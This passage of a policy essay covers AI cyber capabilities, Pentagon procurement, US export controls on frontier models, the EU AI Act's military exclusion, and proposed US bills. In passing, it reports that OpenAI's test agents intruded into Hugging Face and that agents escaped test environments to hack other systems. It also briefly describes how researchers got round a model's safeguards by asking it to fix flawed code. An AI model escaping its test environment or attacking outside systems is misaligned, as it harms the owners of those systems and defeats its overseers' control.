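The episode is good evidence that filters on public models can block defenders' requests when they most need help. It is weaker evidence against vetted access, because programmes such as Trusted Access for Cyber are meant to give defenders a model that answers these requests. Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2 if it had already joined such a programme. A company that applies during an attack may hear back too late, so developers who rely on vetting would need to offer some form of emergency access.

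GLM-5.2 also succeeded because it answered the requests, and nothing suggests that it was more capable than the American models. Its cyber skills were close to those of the older Claude Opus 4.6, so reading the records of an attack apparently did not require the strongest model available. Keeping Mythos-class models from the public may hinder defenders little in this kind of work if they have a slightly weaker model that will answer their requests, though attackers can download the same model.

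Limits on customer access did nothing to prevent the intrusion, because the agents came from OpenAI's own tests. Keeping a model with a few firms reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but each firm can still have an accident.

### The military-technology complex

Mergers have already concentrated the US defence industry in a few firms. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told about two dozen executives to expect deep budget cuts. Over the next two decades, more than 75 defence firms merged into five large contractors, which now receive about a third of the Defense Department's contract money. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* describes how Silicon Valley companies have presented themselves as the cure for the slowness this consolidation caused, and how they have gained political influence in the process.

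The Bulletin examined nine AI companies that had recently won Pentagon awards or owned large stakes in companies that had. Their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, they and their employees increased their donations to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60%. People with ties to technology investors or defence start-ups also hold senior defence posts. These figures show that the companies have more opportunity to influence policy, but they don't show which decisions the companies changed. The nine companies had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year, about 0.6% of a budget of nearly $1 trillion.

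The change in how the Pentagon buys technology may matter more. The Pentagon increasingly uses "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from the usual contracting rules and from the law requiring competition. Since 2016, a company with a successful prototype has been able to move straight to large-scale production without competing again. The Pentagon made about 1,700 of these awards in 2019 and 7,400, worth $18 billion, in 2024. The agreements help small companies that could not survive years of paperwork. Frank Kendall, who once ran Pentagon purchasing, warns that they also make corruption easier and can leave officials unable to hold a contractor to its promises. In 2021 and 2022, the department's inspector general found that the department did not know how many of these agreements it had.

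An armed force that relies on a few suppliers can lose a capability if one of them fails or refuses to provide it. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months, but Palantir's Maven may be harder to replace. Maven connects the models, the data and the officers who use them, and it now has long-term funding. Other countries' forces may have fewer alternatives. Tech Policy Press gives the example of Planet Labs, an American company that withheld its satellite images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request.

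The opposite worry is that a government can compel or punish a supplier, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic. When suppliers compete, a government can replace a company that refuses, so the refusal does less to limit what the government can do. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven. Google did not renew its contract, but Palantir, Anduril, Amazon and later Anthropic carried on the work. If only Google could have done it, its employees might have stopped it. Military policy would then have depended on the moral views of one company's staff, and a law that binds every supplier is a much better way to set limits.

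### Computation thresholds and controls on weights

A government can regulate how a developer trains a model, whether the developer may release it, or what customers do with it. The 2023 US executive order started with training by requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. AI Now's *Mind the Gap* criticises this approach and controls on model weights as products of a debate preoccupied with biological and similar weapons.

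The criticism is sound for military use. The amount of computation used to train a model doesn't show what data it learned from or what its buyer wants it for. The Israeli system Lavender probably fell far below any such threshold. Keeping weights secret doesn't restrain an army that has bought access. For hacking, a threshold at least identifies the most expensive new models, but it would miss much of the danger that Booz Allen found, since cheap software enabled the modest Claude Sonnet 5 to rival Mythos.

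A reporting threshold leaves developers free to train models in any skill. It probably reduces concentration slightly, because the duty falls only on companies that can afford enormous training runs. Controls on releasing model weights increase concentration, because if they keep the weights of strong models off the internet, only the developers and their chosen customers will have access to those models.

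### Washington's limits on release

Under the June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency instead decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for new models.

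Ten days later, in a letter dated 12 June, the Commerce Department used a separate law to require Anthropic to obtain a licence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, a request that either a defender or an attacker could make.

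Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. If these results are right, the order denied attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blames the order on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and its unwillingness to address the government's concerns.

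On 26 June the department let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. CyberScoop expected the filter to make Fable even harder to use for defence. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and a large amount of computing power for research.

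OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company limited the new model to a small group of partners at the government's request and gave officials the partners' names. The administration approved customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI complied with the request, which was not an order, but objected to making such limits a long-term default because they keep the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others.

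The legal basis for the order to Anthropic was weak. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users receive answers and never see the weights, and argues that calling this a release is a considerable stretch. Mayer Brown adds that the department had issued three opinions since 2009 that treated remote use of software as outside its export rules. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, and in a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of the House of Representatives questioned the new use of export powers.

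The government could also use a power with such uncertain limits to punish a company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government neither published the order nor explained why it applied only to Anthropic, which led some people to suspect a link with the Pentagon dispute. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were also worried about hacking skill in general, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got a binding order.

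All these measures applied to the release of models, not their training, and they did not stop OpenAI from testing GPT-5.6 Sol internally in ways that led to the attack on Hugging Face. While they lasted, they increased concentration by limiting the strongest models to government-approved customers. The early access Anthropic promised gives the government a more lasting advantage over everyone else.

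### The European Union's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers more of the training process. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and regulators can ask how they trained a model and what they designed it to optimise. A European official could therefore demand some evidence that would help show whether a company trained a model for hacking. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the act presumes may pose a systemic risk, must also test for serious dangers and reduce them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

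The act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company operates them. The reasons given in its preamble are that national security is the responsibility of each member state and that international law is a better framework for military AI. If a company sells the same model to hospitals and to an army, it still has duties for the civilian product, but the act doesn't govern how the army uses its own system to choose targets, which is the use that most worries critics of military AI. Those critics can still get information about training through the act.

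The act may not fully cover internal testing either. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that such tests fall outside the act because of an exemption for research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026).

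The act's effect on concentration is mixed. Large companies can afford the testing and paperwork more easily than small ones. But the act helps smaller developers by exempting open-source models from some of the documentation, unless the models pose a systemic risk.

### The bills in Congress and Amodei's plan

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it and had passed none, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a separate plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The proposals differ in where they would apply and in how they would probably affect the concentration of these capabilities in a few firms.

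| Proposal | Distinctive provisions | Where it would apply | Probable effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Mainly release | Small |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before release of an advanced model | Release | Increase, especially if open-weight models can't get approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies; liability for unintended harm to third parties; possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Training, release and harm afterwards | Mixed |
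| Amodei's plan | Evaluators inside companies; power to block risky training; a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Training and internal use | Mixed |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have questioned the decision to resume testing, and liability would have given the company a financial reason to stop. But liability could also discourage small developers that can't afford insurance or a long lawsuit.

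David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often by making it harder for new companies to compete. Mandatory tests and resident evaluators could have this effect, since Anthropic can absorb costs that a start-up can't. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, had already backed Amodei's call in September for a slowdown, which makes it easier to suspect that the leaders want to protect their position.

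A company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for the wait Amodei suggested. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days and apply to the companies with the strongest models. Open-weight models trail those models by about four to seven months in cyber skills, so a competitor that was free to keep working could close a large part of the gap during the wait.

An earlier bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress gives the charge more support. It would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Sacks has interests of his own. The Bulletin describes him as a venture capitalist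 who invests in defence technology.

The provisions on training and release could make a model safer before an army buys it, but they would not govern how carefully the army checks a target. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passes, so even if Congress passed it now, they would begin in mid-2028. By then, anyone may be able to download a model as good at hacking as the ones companies restrict today.
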